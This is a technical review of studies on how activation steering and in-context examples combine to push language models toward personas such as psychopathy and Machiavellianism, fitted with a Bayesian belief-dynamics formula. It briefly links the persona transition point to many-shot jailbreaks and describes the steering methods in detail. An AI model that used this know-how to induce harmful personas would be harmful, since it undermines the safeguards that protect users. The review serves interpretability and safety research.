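How sudden the change looks depends on how the language model chooses its answer. At m = 1, the probability of the matching answer is 0.46 after eight examples and 0.54 after ten. A model that always gives its more probable answer would switch from rejecting the persona's view to endorsing it, while one that samples its answers from these probabilities would endorse it only about eight percentage points more often. Steering from m = 0.9 to m = 1.1 with nine examples would also switch the more probable answer. Increasing a makes the change sharper. If a were 10, a change of 0.2 in m could take the probability from 0.27 to 0.73.

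### Three predictions

Bigelow and colleagues draw three predictions from the formula:

- At a fixed steering strength, the probability of the matching answer follows a sigmoid when plotted against N^(1−α). Steering moves this curve sideways without changing its shape.
- At a fixed number of examples, the probability follows a sigmoid as m increases.
- Examples and steering add up in log-odds. The combinations of m and N at which the persona becomes more probable than not therefore form a boundary, which the formula for N* locates.

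An S-shaped curve alone is weak support for the model, because many accounts of learning predict one. Additivity is a stricter test and takes only four measurements. In the worked example, the log-odds are −4 with neither intervention, −1 with nine examples and −2 with m = 2. If the two effects add, the log-odds with both interventions must be 1. If they were 3, steering would have made the examples count for more, so it would have changed γ as well as the starting point.

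### Whether the shift is a prior

Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input. In the worked example, steering with m = 2 raises the prior, the model's belief before it sees any examples, from 0.02 to 0.12. The steered model then responds to examples just as an unsteered model with a prior of 0.12 would.

The constant that steering adds could also be interpreted as evidence. Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to the log Bayes factor, and the total is the same whichever term contains the constant. A shift of 2 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. This could result from prior odds 7.4 times as high or from a fixed piece of evidence, such as a remark that is 7.4 times as probable under the persona as under its complement.

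The simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues fits this second interpretation at least as well. In their model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(m·L(z)), where L(z) resembles a log Bayes factor. Bayes' rule also multiplies probabilities by likelihoods, so steering with m = 2 resembles counting the same evidence twice.

The discount on examples rules out one version of this view, in which steering works like extra examples. In the worked example, steering with m = 1 adds as much to the log-odds as the first in-context example does. If the language model treated steering as one more example, then after 16 in-context examples it would add only √17 − √16, or about 0.12, but under the formula it still adds 1. A shift that stays constant as N grows is therefore evidence against steering as extra examples, though steering could still act as separate evidence that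 the discount doesn't apply to.

Changing the prior can also do less than steering. Once a language model is certain of a persona, it answers as the persona would, and raising the prior further has no effect. Suppose a cruel character describes someone's behaviour as "cruel" 30% of the time, "unkind" 60% of the time and "nice" 10% of the time. If the default assistant uses "cruel" less often than that, no mixture of the two can raise the probability of "cruel" above 30%. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering can raise it almost to 100%. They also found that most words' probabilities rise and then fall, which a change of prior could not produce, because shifting belief between two fixed concepts can move each word's probability in only one direction. The 30% limit has no equivalent in yes/no questions, because the formula assumes that the persona always gives the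 matching answer, which puts the limit at 100%.

Another difficulty is that a prior is set before the evidence arrives and does not need to be reapplied. The steering of Bigelow and colleagues, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Future*, acts throughout the pass in which the network reads the evidence. They call this kind of steering an offset on the log-odds that evidence does not remove. They also tested a one-shot edit, which changes the activations at a few tokens and then stops, and they note that the formula does not cover it. If an experimenter reapplies a shift at every token, its persistence shows little about whether the model would retain it unaided. It is therefore safer to describe the shift as an offset and to treat "prior" as an interpretation.

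The name "prior" also implies that the initial log-odds keep their full weight when evidence arrives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that this was not the case in arithmetic. They recorded how probable various answers were before a language model received any outside information. They then supplied a candidate answer, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. They describe the result with

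final log-odds = weight × initial log-odds + effect of the report

Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on the initial log-odds, but the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. Suppose the initial log-odds of an answer are −4 and a report adds 3. A Bayesian learner would end at −1, a probability of 0.27. With a weight of 0.4, the initial log-odds contribute only −1.6, so the result is 1.4, a probability of 0.80.

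If persona examples weakened the prior in this way, they should also weaken any steering that acts through the prior. A constant steering effect would then suggest that steering acts on something other than the prior. But a single claim about a sum may affect a model differently from a long series of consistent examples. Even within arithmetic, the weight was larger when the candidate answer came from a user's sentence than when the same answer came from a tool.

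### What the discount gives up

For an ideal learner, the belief after eight examples is the prior for the next eight, so 16 independent examples have the same effect whether they arrive together or in two batches. The discount breaks this rule. In the worked example, 16 examples together add 4 to the log-odds, but two batches of eight, each discounted separately, would add 2·√8, or about 5.7. A learner that follows the formula must therefore keep track of how many examples it has seen as well as its current belief.

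The derivation of the discount also conflicts with the resulting formula, because the derivation assumes that the loss on the next matching answer, −log p, falls as a power law in N. In the unsteered worked example, this loss falls from 0.69 after 16 examples to 0.02 after 64, whereas a power law with α = 0.5 would only halve it, to 0.35. The formula may still fit well over the range that Bigelow and colleagues tested.

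Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, instead interpret α as "diminishing returns from correlated observations". An ideal learner would also discount overlapping examples, so the fitted value of α cannot show whether a language model is undervaluing its evidence.

### Rival personas

The complement c′ contains the default assistant, but it also contains every other persona. Many of these would agree with the target on most questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model considers three characters. It starts with a belief of 0.98 in the assistant and 0.01 in each of a psychopath and a narcissist. In each example, the psychopath would give the observed answer with probability 0.9, the narcissist with probability 0.8 and the assistant with probability 0.1. An ideal Bayesian learner would then have these beliefs:

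| Examples | Psychopath | Narcissist | Assistant | Log-odds of psychopath | Probability of matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.6 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 | −2.5 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.7 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 2.4 | 0.89 |

The first example adds 2.1 to the psychopath's log-odds, but each of the last ten adds only about 0.1. The early examples mostly rule out the assistant, which is easy, while the later ones mainly help distinguish the psychopath from the narcissist. So successive examples can add less and less even when the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly. Part of the fitted discount could therefore come from treating all the rival personas as a single alternative.

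The probability of the matching answer is also a poor measure of belief in this case, because a yes/no questionnaire cannot distinguish two personas that usually give the same answer. After four examples, that probability is 0.85, but the belief in the psychopath persona is only 0.61.

Rival concepts also affect the steering term. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of both the psychopath and the narcissist against the assistant. With no examples, the psychopath's log-odds against everyone else rise by 1.9. After ten examples they barely rise, because the narcissist is then almost the only rival and the vector has raised its odds just as much. The shift is the same for any number of examples only if there are just two concepts, or if the vector raises the target's odds by the same factor against every rival.

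Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only binary concepts. The model can be extended to concepts with more than two values, but it quickly becomes complicated. The general formula of Arora and colleagues gives each of M tasks its own prior and specifies how probable each task's examples are under every other task. With five tasks, this requires 30 parameters. Arora and colleagues reduced the number to 15, plus an efficiency coefficient, by assuming that each task gives the same probability to examples from any of the others. Under this assumption, the formula can't represent that a psychopath resembles a narcissist more than he resembles an assistant.

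Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapted the belief dynamics formula to several hypotheses in a different task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a hidden map, either a grid or a ring of 16 words, and mixed the two in one prompt. Each map has its own evidence parameters, and its initial log-odds fall with its complexity:

b = b₀ − λ·(number of bits needed to describe the map)

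The grid needs 96 bits and the ring 64. The fitted λ was positive, meaning that the grid started with lower log-odds. This is consistent with a preference for simple explanations, but two maps are too few to establish one, and they also differ in how many neighbours each word has. Each map has its own sigmoid, so the two beliefs need not sum to one. The maps compete only because more text about one leaves less room for the other.

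In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) later dropped the assumption of two mutually exclusive concepts. They had a language model read stories sentence by sentence and rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each of six emotions applied. A story could score high on both sadness and fear. Emotions with similar ratings also had similar activations, and the distances between pairs of emotions in the ratings correlated at 0.92 with the distances in the activations. In such a space, evidence for one concept can also support its neighbours. For example, evidence that someone is a psychopath also supports their being a narcissist. Because the amount of evidence in free text varies so much between passages, they did not attempt a formula for belief based on text length.

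## How well the model predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula by measuring how language models answered persona questions under hundreds of combinations of examples and steering. The formula closely matched the average answers, even at steering strengths that were not used to fit it. However, the tests were easier than the high correlations suggest. They also provide stronger evidence that the effects of the two interventions add together than they do for the Bayesian explanation of why.

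### The experiments

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions from a public collection. The answers that match the persona are split evenly between "Yes" and "No". Three sets cover the "dark triad" of personality traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning.

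Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that models rarely show by default but can adopt almost completely within 128 examples, which let them observe the whole rise from low to high probability.

For each persona, the researchers tested 25 different numbers of in-context examples, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. The strengths were 0.1 apart between −1 and 1 and further apart outside that range. For each of the 825 combinations, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, added a random question to each, and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona. They formatted the examples as a chat in which the assistant had already answered as the persona would.

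The researchers made the steering vectors by contrastive activation addition and added them at a single layer. To choose the layer, they tried every second one at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 and kept the most effective, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues then fitted the four parameters separately for each persona and model, using 29 of the 33 strengths. Since 29 of the strengths lie between −3 and 3, the fit apparently left out the strongest steering, under which behaviour breaks down. The 29 strengths and 25 shot counts gave 725 averages per fit. Many were close to 1, because the models adopted the personas after relatively few examples. They gave less weight to shot counts that lie close together on a logarithmic scale, to stop this plateau from dominating the fit.

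The researchers checked the fit by cross-validation. They removed three neighbouring strengths at a time (two in one case), fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the averages at the removed strengths.

### What the formula predicted correctly

These are the correlations between predictions and measurements at the removed strengths:

| Model | Probability of matching answer | Transition point N* |
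|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for the probability was also 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B, so the result is not limited to small models.

All three of the formula's predictions held at moderate steering strengths. The probability of the matching answer followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). Positive steering moved the curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering moved it towards more. The probability also followed an S-shaped curve as the steering strength m increased with the number of examples fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, this pattern held from −3 to 3 for the dark triad and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. When the prompt contained many examples, the probability was near its maximum at every strength in these ranges, so steering made little visible difference.

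The third prediction concerns the boundary where the persona becomes more likely than not. It is the most useful in practice, because many-shot jailbreaks depend on crossing it. A developer who had fitted the formula for a persona could estimate how many examples it would take to cross the boundary, and how many more it would take with a given amount of negative steering.

Bigelow and colleagues also tried concepts that models already favour somewhat, such as an interest in science or music. The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.87, which means that the formula accounted for about 76% of the variation instead of 96%. For some of these concepts the probability rose more steeply or levelled off sooner. The narrower range of the data may also explain part of the drop. If all the probabilities lie between 0.6 and 1, an error of a given size lowers the correlation more than if they ran from 0 to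 1.

Another test used an arbitrary labelling rule instead of a persona. The models had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotated the meanings of the three labels. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for rotated and ordinary labels. The correlation was 0.96. The formula can therefore describe how a model adopts either an arbitrary rule or a character, which makes it more general but less informative about personas in particular.

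### Where it fails

At large strengths, the probability of the matching answer returned to about 0.5, even after many examples. The strength at which this happened varied between personas. In Llama 3.1 8B it was highest for narcissism, which also responded least to weak steering and needed the most examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal of the persona. A shorter steering vector could also explain the weak response and the return to 0.5 only at higher strengths, since the same m would move the activations less, but not why narcissism needed more examples.

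An average probability of 0.5 could come from a model that gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities on each question, or from one that favours the same answer on every question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt. A model that answered "Yes" with probability 0.9 to every question would match the persona with probability 0.9 on the half of the questions where "Yes" is the matching answer and 0.1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. Separate results for the "Yes" and "No" questions would distinguish the two cases.

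In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent belief non-linearly, that their method may have missed the right direction, or that the model may not represent the persona as a distinct concept. The formula can describe this case by setting a to zero, so it doesn't count as a wrong prediction. But the formula can't predict whether steering will work in a given model, and the high correlations come from models in which it did.

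The most puzzling failure is that steering vectors calculated after in-context examples had a weaker effect than the one calculated without examples, once they were scaled to its length. If examples strengthen a language model's belief in a persona, activations recorded after many examples might be expected to give a better vector. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with the psychopathy questions in Llama 3.1 8B, placing up to 128 examples before the question-and-answer pair from which they calculated the vector. After the first example, the vector became much longer and its direction changed abruptly. The effect of the scaled vectors recovered slightly as the number of examples grew.

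*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of behaviours. It compared vectors made from seven types of prompt, some of which included five examples. The vectors from different types pointed in different directions, but no type was consistently better, and adding examples did not make steering more reliable.

Bigelow and colleagues do not explain their result. One possible explanation is that the examples change what the contrast measures. Without them, the main difference between the two texts is whether the answer fits the persona. After 20 answers in character, an answer that breaks character also breaks the pattern of the conversation. The vector may then partly represent the difference between expected and surprising answers, which would be of little use for steering towards psychopathy.

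### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

The formula has only four parameters for 725 averages, so overfitting was unlikely. A bigger concern is that the cross-validation was easy. For example, to predict the results at strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the formula could be fitted to results at 0.2 and 0.6. Drawing a line between the neighbouring results might have done nearly as well. Only the groups at the two ends of the range required extrapolation.

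Every fit included measurements at all 25 shot counts for the persona and model being tested. The tests therefore show that the formula can fill gaps in a set of measurements, but not that it can predict the behaviour of a persona nobody has measured. Bigelow and colleagues also did not test whether the first few examples predict the effect of the next hundred, although Arora and colleagues did so for learning curves without steering. A later LessWrong post, *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, extends the framework to biographical facts.

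A correlation also doesn't measure how far the predictions are from the truth. If the real probabilities were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the formula gave 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation would be a perfect 1 despite errors of up to 0.2. Predictions of N* that were always double the true transition point would also correlate perfectly with it. The fitting procedure penalises wrong probabilities, so a bias this large is unlikely in the predicted probabilities, but smaller errors could matter. If the measured probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.35, a correlation of 0.98 is consistent with a typical error of about 0.07.

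Errors at very low probabilities barely affect the correlation. For example, log-odds of −6 and −4 correspond to probabilities of 0.002 and 0.018. A formula that predicted one instead of the other would be off by less than two percentage points in probability, but by a factor of more than seven in the odds of a harmful answer. Such errors matter for safety because a widely used model gives so many answers that even rare harmful ones will occur often. Measuring errors in log-odds would have been a stricter test, and a more natural one for a theory about log-odds.

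### Individual prompts behind the average

Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. They compare this with findings in cognitive science that a group of people can behave optimally on average even when its members don't. The comparison may be apt, but it weakens the claim that steering shifts a model's log-odds by the same amount for every input, because an average cannot show whether the shifts are equal.

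Averaging probabilities across prompts can hide a constant shift in log-odds. For example, if a model's log-odds are −4 on half of its prompts and 4 on the other half, its average probability is 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of 0. If steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds on every prompt, the two probabilities become 0.12 and 0.998, and their average rises to 0.56. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that steering had added about 0.23 to the log-odds.

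Less extreme differences between prompts mostly make the average curve shallower. If log-odds are normally distributed across prompts with standard deviation s, averaging shrinks the apparent log-odds by a factor of roughly √(1 + πs²/8). With s = 2 the factor is 1.6, so a steering effect of 1 would appear as about 0.6. If s stays constant, the effects of examples and steering shrink by the same factor and still appear to add up. But if prompts differ more from one another as the number of examples grows, later examples seem to contribute less than they do, and the fitted discount α would include this error. In either case, the switch to the persona can be more sudden in a single conversation than in the average curve.

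A simple remedy is to average the log-odds instead of the probabilities, as Bhattarai and Alhanai do when they measure steerability. If steering adds the same amount to every prompt's log-odds, the average rises by that amount, however much the prompts differ. But one can't tell from the average whether the prompts respond alike, because a gain of 4 on half of them and 0 on the rest gives the same average as a gain of 2 on all of them.

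Studies of individual prompts found that steering affects them differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that every type of prompt produced vectors with a positive average effect, but the effect varied greatly between test questions.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) provides a more specific test, using words like "some", which readers often take to mean "some but not all". People draw such inferences more readily from certain words than from others. Adding a vector at a fixed strength made four models draw these inferences more often overall. But in all four, the ranking of items by how likely they were to trigger the inference before steering was essentially unrelated to the ranking afterwards. Adding a constant to the log-odds would have kept the ranking the same. The task is very different from a persona questionnaire,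 and noise could have disturbed some of the rankings. Even so, the results show that a steady average shift can coexist with very uneven effects on individual items.

### Additivity without Bayes

Bigelow and colleagues' formula is a logistic regression with two predictors, steering strength and a power of the number of examples. The same equation could describe steering and examples as two unrelated mechanisms that affect the answer, and it would fit equally well, because nothing in it depends on calling one term a prior and the other evidence. The close fit is therefore evidence that the effects add up, but it doesn't favour the Bayesian interpretation over others that predict the same sum.

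Additive effects may be common in language models for reasons unrelated to belief. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that small prompt cues irrelevant to a question also have approximately additive effects on the log-odds of its answer.

Even the evidence for additivity has limits, since Bigelow and colleagues did not compare their formula with a rival. An obvious rival would let steering change how much each example counts:

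log-odds = a·m + b + γ·(1 + δ·m)·N^(1−α)

With δ = 0 this is the original formula. If δ is 0.1, each unit of steering makes every example count 10% more. With the values from the earlier worked example (a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), the probability after 16 examples would then be 0.80 instead of 0.73 at m = 1, and 0.20 instead of 0.27 at m = −1. These differences are no larger than the typical error that a correlation of 0.98 allows. Fitting δ and checking whether it is close to zero would test additivity directly.

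Testing the Bayesian part would require predictions that an ordinary regression does not make. Under Bayes' rule, each example adds its log Bayes factor, which an experimenter could estimate by asking the language model the same questions with and without an instruction to play the persona. If these estimates predicted γ, or which examples moved the language model most, that would support the Bayesian account. Bigelow and colleagues instead estimated γ from the same learning curves it was meant to explain.

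They also don't report steering with random vectors or with vectors for other personas. The balanced questions rule out the possibility that the vector only favours one word, but it could still be making the model generally more callous or contrary. Applying the narcissism vector to the psychopathy questions would show how specific the effect is.

Shih and colleagues found that unrelated vectors could steer Qwen as well as the intended one. They also kept a task the same but changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. This suggests that the vectors pushed the models towards particular words rather than the answers those words now represented.

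### Which tokens the vector reaches

In the formula, steering changes the starting point and does not affect how the model reads the examples. Whether this was true in the experiment depends on where the steering vector was added. If it was added only at the end of the final question, it could not have changed how the network processed the earlier examples. If it was added across the whole prompt, it also changed the activations of the examples, and attention in later layers would have used the altered activations.

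Bigelow and colleagues do not specify which tokens they steered. The open-source library they used, steering-vectors, adds the vector to every input token by default, according to its *Advanced usage* documentation. If they kept this default, they steered thousands of tokens in a prompt with 128 examples, but only the tokens of a single question in a prompt without examples.

Steering the examples could increase or decrease their effect. An answer that endorses manipulation might look even more typical of a psychopath once the vector has shifted its activation in that direction. Or each new answer might have less effect because the persona is already established. Either effect would make γ depend on m, which the additive formula rules out. The good fit suggests that any such effect was modest on average, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

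The default setting also reapplies the steering at every token, so a steady effect after 128 examples doesn't show that the shift would last without continued steering. To separate these effects, an experimenter could steer only the tokens before the examples, only the examples, or only the final question, and compare the learning curves.

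## Whether a steered belief holds up against new evidence

A steered model and a model that has read in-context examples can give the same answer with the same probability and still respond differently to new evidence. Bigelow and colleagues compared steering and in-context examples only by the model's current answers, so they could not have detected such a difference.

Coin tosses show how this can happen. An observer who initially considers every possible bias equally likely predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. The prediction is 0.5 after one head in two tosses (2/4) and also after twenty heads in forty (21/42). If the next toss lands heads, the prediction based on two tosses rises to 3/5, or 0.60, while the one based on forty rises only to 22/43, or 0.51. If instead the next sixteen tosses include only four heads, the predictions fall to 0.30 and 0.43.

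Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction counts for. In the example, the two beliefs have the same content, but one has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 40.

### Measuring content and weight

Li and colleagues measured content and weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They described a coin with an unknown, fixed probability of heads and set the model's belief about it in one of six ways:

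- a record of all the tosses in order
- a summary that states only the number of heads and tails
- a probability reported by a source whose past accuracy was 95% or 55%
- an instruction to assume a certain probability
- a steering vector added to the activations of a record
- activations copied from the end of a long record to the end of a short one

They then measured the belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to heads as the next outcome in the text. The estimate is the model's answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same number each time, but the models often did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, the continuation followed the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74, while the expected count barely responded, with a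 slope of 0.02. When a source reported the probability, the expected count followed it almost exactly, but the continuation did not change with it.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues added the same new tosses to every version, usually sixteen with 25% or 75% heads, and fitted

new prediction = c + a·(old proportion of heads) + S·(new proportion of heads)

w = m·a/S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is the influence of the old belief, S is the influence of the new tosses, and c is a constant. Two of these symbols have different meanings in the belief dynamics model, where m is the steering strength and a is its effect on the log-odds. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16 = 64. If a model understates every difference by half, a and S both halve and w stays the same.

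### The same tosses in two forms

A record and a summary of its counts contain the same evidence about the coin, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either form. These are the measured weights:

| Model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
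| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave a record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and a summary the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Gemma 3 27B gave too few usable answers to the expected-count question. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. Under the expected-count question, Llama 3.1 8B kept to a reported probability whatever the new tosses showed, but under the next-toss question it gave the same report the weight of 54 tosses.

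Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison that needs no fitted weights. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary, so no single correction would fix the error in every model.

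The gap closed when a model reasoned before answering. In their reasoning, three of the Qwen models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. Sixty-four tosses then had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The written count determined the answer even when that count was wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount of the record would change the result, Qwen3.8-27B answered from its own miscount.

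Some proprietary models come close to the right weight without visible reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning mode off, valued 64 tosses at 58 to 64, whether it saw a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol valued a record at 67 to 72 but a summary at only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 66 for both, though it reasoned briefly before almost every reply. So the failures in the table are not common to all current models. Nobody outside the companies can check how these three models arrive at their answers.

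### A belief written into the activations

Li and colleagues computed a steering vector as the difference between the mean activations for records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads. They added or subtracted this vector at the last four or sixteen tokens of a record of sixteen tosses, at one of two depths in the network. They did not steer any later tokens. The gap between the predictions with the vector added and with it subtracted measures the content that steering installed.

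They then appended either sixteen new tosses or an unrelated passage of the same length about a town library. An ideal observer would keep 53% of the original gap between two records of sixteen tosses after seeing sixteen new ones. The table shows the range across the four ways of steering. Li and colleagues ran the library test only with four steered tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
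|---|---|---|---|
| Installed gap, relative to real records | 0.92 to 1.09 | 0.89 to 1.54 | 0.31 to 1.03 |
| Share left after 16 tosses, steered | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| Share left after 16 tosses, real records | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Share left after library passage, steered | 1.56 to 1.66 | 1.00 to 1.07 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Share left after library passage, real records | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

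In the two 8-billion-parameter models, steering produced the same prediction as a real record, but the new tosses then removed most or all of the difference steering had made. The library passage did not remove it, so the loss came from the evidence rather than the extra distance. The models responded to the new tosses about as strongly as they did after a real record. By these figures, the steered belief had less than a third of the weight of a real record in Llama and at most about half in Qwen3-8B.

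In Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, the steered belief survived the new tosses at least as well as a real record did. This contradicted the prediction Li and colleagues had made before running the larger models, that new evidence would erase the steered content. Qwen3.8-27B was the only larger model in which they could test it. Three of every four layers in this hybrid model keep a running state that they update at each token, instead of attending to all the earlier tokens, and an edit might persist in that state. But they steered no other hybrid model, and this one is also newer than the others, so the architecture may not be the cause.

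It's also unclear how much the steered belief in Qwen3.8-27B resembled an ordinary one. With four steered tokens at the shallower layer, 0.61 of the gap remained after sixteen tosses and 0.60 after the library passage, so relevant evidence reduced the gap no more than irrelevant text did. However, steering in this setting had produced less than a third of the natural gap.

Li and colleagues also tried to increase the weight of a short record directly. They took the difference between the activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the activations for a record of 8. The short record's weight stayed between 3 and 5 in Llama, compared with 17 for the long record, and between 2 and 3 in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 21. Copying the activations at the end of the long record into the short one didn't raise the short record's weight either.

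### Re-reading the evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models store no count of the evidence behind a belief. Each time a model answers, it attends to the earlier text again and weights the belief by the evidence it can recover there. A belief formed from a record of tosses still has those tosses in the prompt to support it, but a steered belief has none, so real tosses override it when they are added.

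They tested this in Llama by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all the tokens after the record. Llama had computed the activations for the last 16 tosses while it could still attend to the earlier ones, so a running count could have survived in those activations. It apparently did not, because the record kept only 34% of its influence on the prediction and 29% of its weight, which fell from 14.4 to 4.2. Since content and weight fell together, the test can't rule out a separate store of weight elsewhere.

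The explanation also fits the results with reasoning, since the model can re-read a count it has written. It fits the steering results in Qwen3.8-27B less well, unless the running state partly replaces re-reading.

### Steering once and steering continuously

Researchers differ on which tokens to steer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common choices, which are all the prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, all the answer tokens, or all tokens in both. The vector can be much stronger when it acts on one token. The study's highest strengths for the last prompt token were 50 and 80, depending on the model, compared with 3 for all tokens.

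Li and colleagues also applied the vector at every token, which produces the lasting log-odds offset mentioned earlier. In Llama, the offset stayed constant regardless of the number of tosses that followed, which is close to the assumption in the belief dynamics model. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with more tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the initial prediction but shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 after new tosses. The influence of those tosses on the predicted probability fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Some of this drop is expected, because probabilities respond less to evidence as they move away from one half. Starting from even odds, the largest shift, 2.3, would reduce the response by two thirds, which is less than the measured drop of 85%.

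*VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models away from expressing doubt, shows that a lasting effect can depend heavily on repeated steering. Adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer removed at least 99% of the detected doubt up to the 50th paragraph. To measure the edits' later effects, *VERS* ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without steering. The edits could affect the unsteered tokens only through stored activations, and the probabilities of those tokens hardly changed.

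This appears to conflict with Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering one to five tokens can influence a whole answer. But their model wrote the text that followed, so its own words could carry the effect forward. Li and colleagues supplied all the text, so only the altered activations could carry the effect.

Continuous steering can weaken too. In *DIAL* (2026), steering at every token preserved a concept over a ten-turn conversation better than a prompt given once at the start, but it still scored 0.65 points lower over turns two to ten than on the same requests asked separately.

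A model can sometimes correct itself while a steering vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case it began a probability problem by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and returned to the problem. It explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% for the smaller models. The off-topic text seems to trigger most of these corrections, since an unsteered model corrected itself even more often when the researchers gave it an off-topic opening. A model's own output can thus act as evidence that weakens or strengthens the effect of steering.

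### What kind of prior steering could be

Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior. They illustrate this with a happiness vector, which should make a model's answers happier even when the prompt is not happy. The example describes a general shift but does not specify how much evidence should be needed to outweigh it.

If there are only two fixed concepts, the prior is a single number, the log-odds between them, and enough contrary evidence will always overturn it. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) measured a case in which meaningful variable names led models to expect a familiar numerical relation, but the examples in the prompt followed a rival one. The fitted prior probability of the familiar relation was 0.92 in Gemini 3 Flash, 0.90 in Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.81 in GPT-5.2. Each contrary example multiplied the odds of the rival by 1.52, 1.35 and 1.58 respectively, so the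 rival becomes more probable after six, eight and four examples. The names still set a real prior, even though eight or fewer examples could overturn it. By the same reasoning, the collapse of a steered belief under contrary evidence does not refute the account of Bigelow and colleagues.

Their formula even predicts that equal answers can have different futures. With the invented values used earlier, the log-odds are (steering strength) − 4 + √N, where N is the number of examples. Three combinations of steering and examples give even odds, but nine more matching examples then have different effects:

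| Steering strength | Examples so far | Probability now | After nine more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The belief that rests on steering alone moves furthest, entirely because the formula gives new examples less weight when there have already been many. An ideal learner choosing between two fixed concepts would respond the same way in all three cases.

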